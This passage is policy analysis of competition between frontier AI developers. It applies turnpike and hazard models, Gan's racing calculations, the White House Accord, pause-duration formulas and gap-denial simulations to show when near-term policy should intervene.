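The length of the horizon can determine which rest point the best path approaches. In one of Trélat and Zuazua's examples, the best path from a starting value of −2 stays near −1.93 if the horizon is shorter than about 2.3, and goes to 0.06 if it is longer. Staying at the second rest point is better, but a short horizon doesn't leave enough time to make up for the losses from getting there. An AI developer could similarly avoid an expensive change in its safety practices if it expected to reach the milestone soon, even if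 the change would benefit it in the long run.

Some quantities can keep changing on a turnpike while others stay constant. In a 1,500-metre race, the runner's speed is almost constant except at the start and finish, although the runner's position keeps changing. Similarly, under pacing, capability keeps rising while its distance above the safety threshold stays at zero. The plan of pacing until 3.7 years before a known end and then racing follows this pattern. With only 18 months left, the firms never enter the pacing phase.

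Some of these results also apply to games. *Turnpike properties in linear quadratic Gaussian N-player differential games* (2025) shows that equilibrium strategies and states in these games stay exponentially close to their long-run counterparts for most of a long horizon. *Turnpike Estimates and Limiting Behavior for N-Player Differential Games under Displacement Monotonicity* (2026) extends this kind of result to a wider class of random games, under a technical condition on the players' costs. Each player in these games commits to a plan, so the games can't include a threat like the grim trigger. The results also don't help an analyst choose between racing and pacing when both are equilibria.

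### A checklist

An analyst can use an equilibrium output as it stands if all of the following are true:

1. **It covers the right date.** The output describes what happens on the way to the milestone, or it is a rest point that the firms will reach well before then. An equilibrium for fast variables also qualifies if the slow ones will hardly move in that time.
2. **It starts from the right place.** The solution applies to today's capabilities and safety level, and not only to firms that start level on the threshold.
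3. **The ending is right.** If the milestone ends the game, the model includes what each firm gets afterwards and how much a small lead is worth.
4. **The parameters last.** Payoffs, research speeds and hazards stay roughly the same until the milestone, and any later change that firms already expect is in the model.
5. **Firms can respond in time.** They notice a rival's departure within the longest lag that the equilibrium allows.
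6. **The equilibria agree.** Either there is only one, or all of them give nearly the same value for the output in question. Otherwise the analyst should report the range.
7. **Firms have a way to coordinate their expectations.** They might have learned from earlier rounds, as people did in two of Roth and Erev's three games, or they might have a public agreement that they all believe.

If only the third or fourth condition fails, the analyst can often correct the ending or the parameters and solve the game again. If the seventh fails, the analyst needs a model of how firms form and revise their beliefs, because a better solution to the same game won't help.

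## Choosing the outputs that inform near-term policy

A model's full path gives a value for every variable on every date, far more than a policymaker can use. Five outputs cover most questions about the next few years. In the table, $\lambda$ is the hazard and $t$ is the time from today to the date of interest.

| Output | Definition | Policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative hazard by a date | $\lambda$ added up from today to $t$ | How likely is a catastrophe before then? |
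| Probability of crossing a threshold before a date | Chance that some quantity reaches a stated level at least once by $t$ | How likely is an event that nobody can undo? |
| Gap at the milestone | Leader's capability minus the follower's when the milestone arrives | Who will be ahead, and how much delay can the leader afford? |
| Peak risk | Highest value of $\lambda$ up to $t$ | Does the policy stay within a regulator's limit? |
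| Time above the safety threshold | Months up to $t$ in which capability is ahead of safety | How long must temporary safeguards last? |

Cumulative hazard is usually the best single output for comparing policies over a fixed period. A cumulative hazard of $\Lambda$ gives a catastrophe probability of $1-e^{-\Lambda}$. For example, a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which gives a probability of about 11 percent. Fudenberg and Koh's finite-date bound applies to cumulative hazard.

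The chance of crossing a threshold by some date can be much higher than the chance of being past it on that date. In the earlier example, two developers start out pacing and then switch at random between racing and pacing. After five years, the probability that they are racing is 56 percent, but the probability that they have raced at some point is 70 percent. The higher figure matters if a single month of racing could do permanent harm.

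The gap at the milestone shows whether the leader would keep its lead after a slowdown. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US developers halted, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. A US policy that caused two years of delay could have a low hazard and still put China ahead, unless China slowed down too.

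Peak risk is a suitable output for a regulator who sets a risk limit, such as the AI Futures Project's example of 1 percent existential risk per company per month. Time above the safety threshold matters most in models like Fudenberg and Koh's, where there is no risk below the threshold. This output doesn't measure how dangerous the time above the threshold is, so an analyst should report it together with a hazard rate.

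### Two sources of hazard

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* is good for practising with these outputs because its model tracks capability, safety and hazard month by month. The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from the Automated Coder milestone to TED-AI. A capability index $F$ runs from 0 to 1 over this period.

Each lab's computing power $K$ doubles every six months. The lab uses a share $x$ of it for capability research and a share $s$ for safety research, and serves customers with the rest. In the numerical version of the model,

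$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \phi(F)\sqrt{xK}$$

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \sigma\,y(s)$$

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\frac{dF}{dt}\right]e^{-S}$$

The first equation gives the speed of capability research. The factor $\phi$ rises tenfold between the two milestones because better AI speeds up research. Speed also grows with the square root of computing power, so a lab needs four times the computing power to go twice as fast.

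In the second equation, $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge. The multiplier $y(s)$ is 1 when a lab uses 5 percent of its computing power for safety research, and quadrupling that share raises it only to 1.5. With $\sigma$ at 0.086 a month, a year of safety research at the 5 percent share cuts the hazard at every later capability level to 36 percent of what it would have been without that research.

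The third equation divides the hazard into two parts:

- **State hazard**, $h(F)$, is the danger of having AI of a given capability in use. It accrues every month.
- **Step hazard**, $k(F)\,dF/dt$, is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It accrues with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes.

A lab moving at half speed takes the same steps but spends twice as long at each level. Slowing down therefore reduces risk only if the safety knowledge gained in the extra time more than offsets the added state hazard. In Gan's calibration, slowing down would make a catastrophe more likely if safety knowledge did not grow. A pause stops step hazard immediately, but state hazard continues and falls only as safety knowledge grows.

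### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan assumes three labs. A catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three would have earned. A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

To find out how fast the labs go, Gan calculates the value of a month, which is how much the cumulative hazard falls when labs slow down enough to arrive one month later. A common rule that sets one research share for all the labs, to maximise their joint payoff, accepts another month of delay if it is worth at least the monthly discount rate $r$, or 0.25 percent. A racing lab needs much more:

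$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi = 0.75\% + 7.5\% \approx 8.3\%$$

Here $N$ is the number of labs, $\kappa$ measures how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and $\pi$ is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first term is larger than $r$ because each lab counts only its own third of the hazard. The second term reflects each lab's fear of losing the prize.

Racing labs use 50 percent of their computing power for capability research and reach TED-AI in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they use 0.06 percent and reach it in 69 months, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe.

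Three quarters of the cumulative hazard from racing falls in the last three months, when the labs cover the second half of the capability index. The timing figures in the next paragraph and the month 18 figures in the table below are new calculations from Gan's equations.

The chance of catastrophe is 15 percent by month 12, 29 percent by month 15 and 75 percent by month 18. Spreading the same total risk evenly over the 18 months would put the 12-month figure at 60 percent. The hazard peaks at the end, at a level that would give a 70 percent chance of catastrophe if it lasted a month. Each lab passes the AI Futures Project's example limit of 1 percent a month after about 11 months and stays above it for the remaining seven.

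The next table compares racing with three ways of going slower, assuming that every lab does the same thing.

| Policy | Capability index at month 18 | Chance of catastrophe by month 18 | Months to TED-AI | Chance of catastrophe by TED-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 1.00 | 75% | 18 | 75% |
| Best fixed share with at most 12 months' delay | 0.19 | 8% | 30 | 47% |
| 12-month pause, then the full-speed path | 0.10 | 3% | 30 | 40% |
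| Common rule | 0.01 | 2% | 69 | 6% |

The three slower policies appear similar in risk at month 18, but their final risks range from 6 to 47 percent. By then, they have mostly postponed the dangerous period. Comparing policies at a fixed date is fair when they change the hazard without moving the milestone. If a policy moves the milestone, the analyst should report the risk up to the milestone as well as the risk up to the date.

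### The 75 percent is an input

None of this is evidence that racing has a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Gan took the figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and set the model's hazard to reproduce it. The same is true of several other numbers:

- **The 18-month takeoff** comes from the same worked example.
- **The 50 percent research share** is imposed, and Gan chose $\kappa$ so that racing labs would pick it.
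- **The three quarters of hazard in the second half of the capability index** is an assumption.
- **The 40 percent after a pause** is the AI Futures Project's guess for a system of strict risk assessments, which Gan applied to a 12-month pause in order to fit $\sigma$.

The calculated results under the common rule, 69 months and 6 percent, depend on all of these inputs. Gan also tries a full-speed risk of 25 percent. The common rule then reduces it to 3.8 percent, removing 21 percentage points instead of 69. The value of a month at the racing speed falls from 8.3 to 1.7 percent.

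If the risk during a full-speed takeoff is below about 11.8 percent, the model can't explain why labs would choose a 50 percent research share. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, but Gan notes that the risk during a full-speed takeoff should be higher than a general estimate.

The same problem arises if the takeoff takes less than about 13 months, which is a serious possibility given the AI Futures Project's more recent forecasts. Gan instead keeps $\kappa$ at its original value. With a nine-month takeoff, labs then use 95 percent of their computing power for capability research, arrive in seven months and have a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they would take 63 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 10 percent.

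So the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size. The share of the risk due to the prize is also uncertain, because it depends on the order in which changes are made. Removing the prize's reward for speed closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if this is done first, but only another 39 percent if each lab already counts all the hazard from its own research.

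### What fixed research shares leave out

Under the common rule, if labs hold their research share constant until TED-AI, their progress is oddly uneven. They cover about 1 percent of the capability index by month 18 and reach the halfway point only after 64 months. They then cover the second half in less than five months, because their computing power and their AI have both improved so much.

The AI Futures Project raises the same problem with its own proposal for constant compute shares. Most of the extra time comes at low capability levels, but the project would rather slow down later, when the risk is higher and AI can do more of the safety work. In Gan's calibration, early safety research is just as productive as later research, so the model may overstate how much those first 64 months would help.

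Under both the pause and the best fixed share with 12 months' delay, the labs in the table of policies reach TED-AI at month 30 and spend 5 percent on safety, so comparing the two shows how much the fixed share matters. The risk is 40 percent with the pause and 47 percent with the fixed share, because after a pause the labs reach each level below TED-AI later, when they have more safety knowledge.

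In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) lets a single lab change how it allocates computing power over time. The lab puts all its computing power into safety for a year, then repeats the full-speed path. By then it has four times as much computing power, so it can follow that path with one eighth of the total instead of one half and put the rest into safety. The final risk is 8 percent with the same 12-month limit on delay, even if safety research is less productive than in the baseline. Much of the improvement over 47 percent must come from the extra safety research rather than from timing alone.

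Customers' losses under that policy also depend on the period measured. They lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, but all of it over the first two, because the lab stops serving them.

Fixed shares also prevent labs from responding to one another. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to adopt the common research share would collapse, because each lab would gain by speeding up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can sometimes sustain pacing by threatening to race if a rival does. Labs in Gan's model can't make that threat, so Gan's model is better evidence about labs that can't see what their rivals are doing than about labs that can.

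### One lab's restraint and open publication

If only one lab adopts the common rule's 0.06 percent research share, Gan finds that its two rivals slow down only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction the common rule would achieve. Most of this reduction comes from the restrained lab's own cut in research, since the risk would have fallen to about 61 percent even if the rivals hadn't reacted.

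A lab would hesitate to restrain itself this much because it would reach TED-AI four years after its rivals, which take about 20 months, and would have roughly a 1 percent chance of the prize. Milder restraint sets the lab back less but also reduces the risk less. At a 10 percent share, one lab acting alone reduces the risk to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three do it.

The rivals could also react in the opposite way. They respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too if the prize is large compared with what each lab is worth without it, and by speeding up if the prize is comparatively small. Gan's baseline is exactly on the boundary between these two cases.

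Open publication removes the reason to race. If every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, all labs work from the same frontier and none can get ahead. Each lab's research also advances that shared frontier, so the lab bears the full hazard its research adds. Gan shows that the labs then choose the same average research effort as under the common rule.

This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that teams are safest when they know nothing about one another. In their model, information only reveals who is ahead, whereas publication in Gan's model eliminates the lead.

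Publication would work less well in practice than in the model. A delay of a few months would restore part of the head start, labs could keep their best findings private, and foreign rivals could read whatever was published. The model leaves out this last problem, which could be decisive for a government that cares about the gap with China.

### The White House Accord

Near-term policy in the United States currently relies on voluntary safety commitments, mainly the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" here is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*).

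The accord asks each company for four layers of protection:

1. Internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent board committee that oversees the results.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the constitution "morally binding" and that Amodei, who signed it for Anthropic, called it only "a start." The constitution sets no penalties, though its text leaves room for later laws. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

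Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, since it doesn't limit speed. This follows almost directly from how the model works, because labs remain free to choose their research shares and the prize still rewards arriving early.

The accord could still make the race safer. Gan assumes that every lab raises its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, which the companies have not promised. The racing risk then falls from 75 to 54 percent. It would have fallen to about 46 percent if the labs had kept their research share at 50 percent, but they raise it to 75 percent. With the same safety share under a common rule, the risk would be 4 percent.

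That response is probably too strong. Labs that spend 25 percent on safety and 75 percent on capability research have nothing left for customers, which they accept only because the model leaves out customer revenue. Real labs need that revenue, so they would probably keep more of the safety gain than Gan's labs do.

The model also can't show whether the audits will work. One useful test is whether auditors estimate each company's monthly risk, since a government would need those estimates to enforce a limit on peak risk. Gan notes that the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so outsiders may not know whether auditors make these estimates.

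### When the better long-run policy is worse by the milestone

Policy rankings can reverse even when nobody disputes the model. Suppose the hazard is now 4 percent a month, and a government can choose between two policies. Policy A builds strong institutions slowly, and the hazard tends to 0.2 percent a month with a time constant of 36 months. Policy B introduces weaker safeguards quickly, and the hazard tends to 1 percent with a time constant of three months. (After one time constant, 63 percent of the distance to the long-run level has gone.) In percent a month,

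$$\lambda_A = 0.2 + 3.8\,e^{-t/36} \qquad\qquad \lambda_B = 1 + 3\,e^{-t/3}$$

Anyone who looked only at the long-run hazard would choose A, which is five times as safe. But adding up the hazard to month 18 gives

$$\Lambda_A = 0.036 + 1.368\,(1-e^{-0.5}) \approx 0.574$$

$$\Lambda_B = 0.18 + 0.09\,(1-e^{-6}) \approx 0.270$$

These correspond to catastrophe probabilities of about 44 percent under A and 24 percent under B.

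| Output | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe by month 18 | 44% | 24% |
| Chance of catastrophe by year 5 | 71% | 50% |
| Chance of catastrophe by year 10 | 79% | 72% |
| Chance of catastrophe by year 20 | 84% | 92% |
| Peak hazard, per month | 4% | 4% |
| Time with a hazard above 2% a month | 27 months | 3 months |
| Time with a hazard above 1% a month | 56 months | For ever |
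| Long-run hazard, per month | 0.2% | 1% |

A's monthly hazard falls below B's after about four years and eight months, but its cumulative hazard becomes lower than B's only after about 13 years. By then, the chance that a catastrophe has happened is 81 percent under either policy.

The other outputs don't all favour the same policy. Peak hazard is the same for both, because both start at 4 percent. A regulator with a limit of 2 percent a month would prefer B, which meets it 24 months sooner. With a limit of 1 percent, the regulator would prefer A, because hazard under B never quite falls that low. An analyst should therefore choose and justify the threshold before seeing which policy it favours.

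The ranking at month 18 depends on how quickly A takes effect. If A's time constant were less than about six and a half months, A would already be better by month 18. So if the two sides in a policy debate agree about the long run but disagree about the next 18 months, evidence about how long the institutions take to build would be more useful than a better estimate of the final hazard.

### When to report long-run outputs too

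The month-18 result assumes that the milestone comes at month 18. If it has the same chance of arriving every month, with a median wait of two years, the chance of a catastrophe before it arrives is 47 percent under A and 31 percent under B. The median wait would have to be about 24 years for A to do as well as B. Few forecasts put advanced AI that far away, but some have a long tail. In August, Lifland gave even AC a 10 percent chance of arriving after October 2070. Someone with that view should see the long-run figures too, weighted by how likely they are to matter.

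Policymakers also need long-run outputs if the danger continues after the milestone. Gan stops counting hazard at TED-AI, assuming that such an AI, if still under control, could help align its successors. If that assumption is wrong, a policy that reaches the milestone safely could leave a high hazard in place for decades.

For policies like A and B, the long-run output to report is the monthly hazard. The eventual probability of a catastrophe can't be used to compare them, because any constant hazard above zero makes that probability 100 percent. At a hazard of 1 percent a month, the chance of having avoided a catastrophe halves about every six years, while at 0.2 percent it halves about every 29 years.

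B's poor long-run hazard is a weak objection to adopting it now if the government can replace B later or build A's institutions while B is in force. But if the government adopts B through a treaty or a law that will be hard to amend, it may be stuck with that hazard. The long run also affects the near term when firms slow down today because of what they expect their rivals to do later, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium.

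In these cases, the analyst can report the risk up to the milestone, the long-run hazard, and when the ranking reverses. The ranking of A and B reverses after 13 years, and a policymaker can judge whether that is soon enough to matter without accepting any single forecast of the milestone.

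## Choosing when to intervene

A policy can take effect months or years after someone proposes it, and by then the competition may have changed. Ecologists who manage lakes and fisheries have the same problem. *Management implications of long transients in ecological systems* (Francis, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) uses six cases to show how the best action depends on whether the current state will last and whether the manager wants to keep it.

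### Staying, leaving and preparing

A foreign species may arrive where a native competitor is thriving. If the nearly invader-free state is a saddle, the invader will eventually establish itself, so managers have to keep pushing the system back. Francis and colleagues simulated four responses, each used at most once a year when the invader passed a set density. Removing both species worked best, because they assumed this could bring the invader closest to zero. Adding natives alone worked much less well and had to be done far more often.

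They then fitted a model to simulated data on the mistaken assumption that the invader-free state was stable. All four responses now looked about equally good, so a manager might have chosen to add natives because it was cheap.

In other cases the manager wants to move the system out of its current state. At Cedar Creek in Minnesota, several years of added nitrogen allowed two European species to displace a diverse mix of native grasses. The European species stayed for decades after the nitrogen stopped. Their dominance may now be stable, or it may be a slow passage past a saddle, after which the natives will return by themselves. Mowing and removing the litter should help in both cases, but waiting would work only in the second.

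A polluted lake can also stay cloudy long after managers reduce the phosphorus flowing into it. Eight European and US lakes took between 5 and 30 years to respond. If a ghost is causing the delay, managers can shorten it by cutting the inflow further, which changes the conditions, or by adding alum to bind phosphorus already in the lake, which changes the state.

Sometimes a manager can at best prepare for a sudden shift. In a model of a lake fishery, young fish need fallen wood for shelter, and the wood takes decades to replace. Under a fixed harvest rule, the fish can collapse and take a long time to recover. A rule that adjusts to the fish stock and accounts for the wood avoids the collapse.

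These cases have counterparts in AI competition, but only by analogy:

- **Staying near parity.** In Sytsma's "development flywheel" scenario with slack hardware, only the average of the quality and deployment gaps grows, at 0.7 a year. A policy that shrinks one gap by widening the other equally has no lasting effect. Halving both gaps delays divergence by about a year, so a government would have to do it again every year.
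- **Leaving a race.** Suppose a new law removes the incentive to race, but developers change their habits only gradually. The ghost that delayed the end of the pacing agreement would then delay the end of the race by the same 23 months, or nine months if the new incentive were four times as strong. A one-off joint pause that moved $x$ straight from −0.1 to 0.1 would cut the 23 months to seven.
- **Preparing for a shift.** A government that can't tell whether an agreement is stable can get the power to halt development before it needs it.

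Francis and colleagues recommend testing each plan against the possibility that the manager is wrong about whether the current state is permanent. They also warn against judging results too early, since a new marine reserve can take many decades to restore slow-maturing fish. Similarly, a hardware gap that halves every five years shrinks by only 7 percent in the first six months, which is hardly enough to tell whether a policy is working.

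### RAND's experiments with a five-fold gap

Sytsma tested what a follower can still achieve after falling well behind. Sytsma took only the simulations that reached a 100-fold income gap, restarted each from the moment the leader's income first passed five times the follower's, and applied one of two policy packages for the rest of the run.

- **Full-stack denial** restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and to the supply chains it needs to expand. The medium version cuts learning from deployment and reinvestment in hardware by 20 percent each, and makes hardware bottlenecks 40 percent more severe. It also lowers the self-feedback of the technology gap by 0.04 and that of the hardware gap by 0.02.
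- **Ecosystem containment** uses standards, procurement rules and limits on platform access to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. The medium version cuts deployment feedback by 20 percent and learning by 10 percent, and lowers the self-feedback of the deployment gap by 0.02.

The weak versions make these changes half as large, and the strong versions make them one and a half times as large. The table gives the share of runs that avoided a 100-fold gap by year 20. "Self-improvement" means a technology lead increases its own growth.

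| Package | Strength | With self-improvement | Without self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

The 92.8 percent figure is less encouraging than it looks, because it comes from only about 80 runs, or 4 percent of those that reached 100-fold. Strong denial succeeds in about 15 percent of all runs that reached 100-fold.

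The 11.5 percent figure partly reflects the parameter values Sytsma chose. Strong denial lowers the technology self-feedback by 0.06, but Sytsma drew the self-feedback from a range that goes up to 0.5. The policy therefore stops self-improvement only in runs where self-improvement was already weak. A package that reduced the self-feedback by 0.3 would do much better, though it's unclear whether any government could achieve that against a rival.

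Some of the successes may also be only delays. If a run would have reached a 100-fold gap in year 15, a six-year delay counts as avoiding it. But strong denial kept the final gap below 50-fold in 85.5 percent of the runs without self-improvement, so most of those successes ended well below 100-fold.

We can't estimate from these experiments how often a five-fold gap is a false alarm, because they include only runs that would otherwise have reached a 100-fold gap. The experiments also assume that the policies work immediately, and the model leaves out political responses such as new alliances. Sytsma does not recommend either package.

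### Earlier or stronger

Sytsma also varied when the follower acts. With self-improvement, strong denial avoids a 100-fold gap about 25 percent of the time if the follower acts early, but this percentage falls quickly as the follower acts later. Sytsma concludes that the timing of denial matters more than its strength.

I'd put it more weakly than that if the follower can afford a strong policy: 

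without self-improvement, strong denial works about equally well across the early trigger points, and only the weak and medium versions clearly lose force with delay. With self-improvement, going from medium to strong at the five-fold trigger nearly doubles the success rate, which is about as much as acting early does for the strong package.

How long a trigger leaves depends on how fast the gap is growing. In an unstable run, the logarithm of the income ratio eventually grows at some rate $g$, so the time from a ratio of $R_1$ to a ratio of $R_2$ is

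$$\frac{1}{g}\ln\frac{\ln R_2}{\ln R_1}$$

From five-fold to 100-fold, this time is $1.05/g$. That is 5.3 years in Sytsma's "intelligence explosion" scenario with binding hardware, where $g$ is 0.20 a year, but only 1.5 years for the flywheel, where $g$ is 0.70 a year.

A policy that takes time to start needs an earlier trigger. The next table gives the income ratio at which a follower would have to begin to have the policy in force by the time the gap was fivefold.

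| Time needed to start the policy | Gap grows at 0.2 a year | Gap grows at 0.5 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| 18 months | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| 3 years | 2.4 | 1.4 |

With fast growth and a three-year delay, the follower would have to act when the leader's income was only 1.4 times its own. Many gaps of that size would never become dangerous, so a government with slow instruments has to accept more false alarms.

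### How long real instruments take

Voluntary commitments can start quickly. The White House Accord originally had no deadlines, but its signatories later set a deadline of about three months after signing for hiring auditors. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so three months is the lead time only for hiring them.

Laws take longer. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three serious proposals before the US Congress in early December, none of which is law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

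- **The FRONTIER Act** is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act** would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would also let the government limit how fast capabilities, or the inputs to developing them, may grow.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain emergency powers to halt development or release, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. Congress would have to pass the act first. Drafting can be fast, as when the original FRONTIER Act went from a discussion draft to a bill in seven weeks (*Congress moves at tech pace*), but getting a vote is harder. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee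 this Summer*).

Deadlines can also slip after a law passes. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for many high-risk uses, such as hiring, were due two years later. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay shows how long a government can take to put AI rules into practice, although these duties aren't aimed at the race between frontier developers.

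The formula used earlier for factories gives the chance that a milestone arrives before an instrument starts.

| Instrument | Lead time | Median wait of 9 months | Median wait of 2 years | Median wait of 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring auditors under the accord | 3 months from signing | 21% | 8% | 3% |
| Most SAFE AI Act measures | 18 months from enactment | 75% | 41% | 19% |
| First postponed EU duties | 40 months from entry into force | 95% | 69% | 37% |

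A law that takes 18 months would be in place well within the 5.3 years that Sytsma's slower scenario leaves after a five-fold gap, but probably too late for a milestone with a median wait of nine months. The two cases aren't directly comparable, because Sytsma measures time from the arrival of AI that can replace human labour, and the follower in that model is trying to restrain a rival, while the US bills regulate a country's own developers.

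Developers could in principle slow down sooner than any law could make them. Amodei called for pacing in September, and in late November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed standards to keep people in control. Under their proposal, labs would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring this by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in December that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. These are still proposals, so their lead time is unknown.

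### Whether slowing down prolongs the danger

A slowdown can do harm if the present is already dangerous. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner distinguish the risk of being in a state from the risk of a transition between states, much like Gan's state hazard and step hazard. Leaving a dangerous state sooner reduces state risk, while slowing down reduces transition risk only if haste makes each transition more dangerous.

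Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that accelerating technology in general usually lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, because society spends less time at each level of technology and is willing to give up more for safety as it becomes richer. The main reply to the objection is that their argument concerns accelerating all technology, including the technology that makes people safer, whereas a pause in frontier AI development can leave safety research running.

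We can combine the two sides in one formula. Suppose developers pause for $\tau$ months. The hazard from existing AI starts at $h$ a month, the rest of the path to the milestone would add a cumulative hazard of $\Lambda$ if they didn't pause, and safety work during the pause reduces both at a rate of $\sigma$ a month. If they then follow the same path as before, the total cumulative hazard is

$$\frac{h}{\sigma}\left(1-e^{-\sigma\tau}\right)+\Lambda e^{-\sigma\tau}$$

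The first term is the extra exposure during the pause, and the second is the reduced danger afterwards. The pause lowers the total if

$$\sigma\Lambda > h$$

So pausing helps when a month of safety work removes more of the future danger than a month of waiting adds.

For example, let $h$ be 0.5 percent a month and $\Lambda$ be 0.4, which means a 33 percent chance of catastrophe without a pause. If safety work reduces the hazard by 5 percent a month, a 12-month pause lowers that chance to 23 percent. If safety work reduces the hazard by only 1 percent a month, the same pause raises the chance slightly, to 34 percent. The break-even rate is 1.25 percent a month.

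Whether a pause helps therefore depends mainly on the value of $\sigma$ during it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose racing in *Against racing to AGI*, but they give the best reason to think $\sigma$ might be low. Alignment research may need more capable systems, both to study and to help with the research, so slowing AI down would slow safety work too. In the example, a pause still helps unless it cuts the rate of safety progress by more than three quarters. But nobody has measured $\sigma$, and a pause that also stopped researchers from using the strongest existing models could easily reduce it a lot.

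The condition also explains why the best time to act can differ between problems. Sytsma's follower should act early because the gap is self-reinforcing. A developer that can delay only for a limited time may do better to wait, because $\Lambda$ can stay large until late in the process. In Gan's racing case, 88 percent of the cumulative hazard is still ahead after 12 of the 18 months. The risk of waiting is that the developer may have only three months left when it expects six.

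### Setting a trigger, a duration and an exit

If the milestone date is uncertain, a government can make these choices in the following order:

1. **Decide what to protect.** A policy meant to keep rivals close needs a trigger based on the gap between them, while a policy meant to prevent a catastrophe needs one based on hazard or capability. Sytsma suggests also watching how fast deployment is growing, how intensively the leader is investing in hardware and how much it learns from deployment, since these can show that a lead is starting to reinforce itself.

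2. **Start slow instruments first.** Suppose the government accepts a 10 percent chance that the milestone comes before the policy is ready. With a constant arrival rate, it has to start when the median wait is 6.6 times the policy's lead time. That is almost ten years for an 18-month law and 20 months for a three-month measure. With the AI Futures Project's median waits of 9 to 22 months for TED-AI, only measures that take between about six weeks and three months would qualify. A slow law can still be worth passing, but it needs something like the SAFE AI Act's emergency powers to cover the period before it starts.

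3. **Set the trigger below the danger level.** The government should allow for the time it takes to notice a change as well as the time it takes to act. It should also use more than one measure, so that a developer can't avoid the trigger by gaming a single test. If the trigger would often go off unnecessarily, the first response can be cheap and reversible, such as extra audits, with a halt reserved for a higher level.

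4. **Choose a duration.** Let $c$ be the cost of another month of delay, in the same units as cumulative hazard. It includes delayed benefits and any other danger that advanced AI would remove, such as a pandemic it could prevent. When $\sigma\Lambda - h$ is greater than $c$, the best duration is

$$\tau^* = \frac{1}{\sigma}\ln\frac{\sigma\Lambda-h}{c}$$

In the example with $\sigma$ at 5 percent, this pause lasts 36 months if $c$ is 0.25 percent and eight months if $c$ is 1 percent. If safety research has diminishing returns, the pause should be shorter. A country pausing alone also has to consider its rivals. If a rival's median wait for the milestone is two years, the rival has a 21 percent chance of reaching it during an eight-month pause and a 65 percent chance during a 36-month pause.

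5. **Tie the exit to evidence.** The government could halt development when auditors put the hazard above 1 percent a month, and end the halt only after three months below 0.5 percent. Using a lower level for the exit prevents small changes in the estimates from switching the policy on and off. A fixed date is useful as a deadline for reviewing the halt, but ending it automatically on that date would ignore whatever the government had learned.

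6. **Check what will happen after the exit.** Managers of Lake Christina in Minnesota cleared the water by removing fish that feed on plankton. It stayed clear for as long as ten years, but always turned cloudy again, because cloudy water was probably the lake's only stable state. A halt that leaves the incentive to race unchanged could fail in the same way. Developers may also have far more computing power by the end of a pause, so a limit on how fast they can resume may matter as much as the pause itself.

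The government should repeat these steps whenever forecasts change substantially. A change as large as the two-year shift in Kokotajlo's median for AC is enough to turn an 18-month law from a reasonable plan into one that would probably arrive too late.

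## Checking a transient result for error

An analyst has to rely on a model's path to time an intervention, and calculating the path usually takes more inputs than calculating the rest point. In Gan's gap equation, the rest point depends only on the ratio $(\nu-a)/\delta$. If the net speed $\nu-a$ and the diffusion rate $\delta$ both doubled, the gap would settle in the same place but get there twice as fast. To find the gap in month 18, the analyst needs each rate separately, the starting gap, and any intervening events in the right order. Nobody has measured these inputs well for AI developers.

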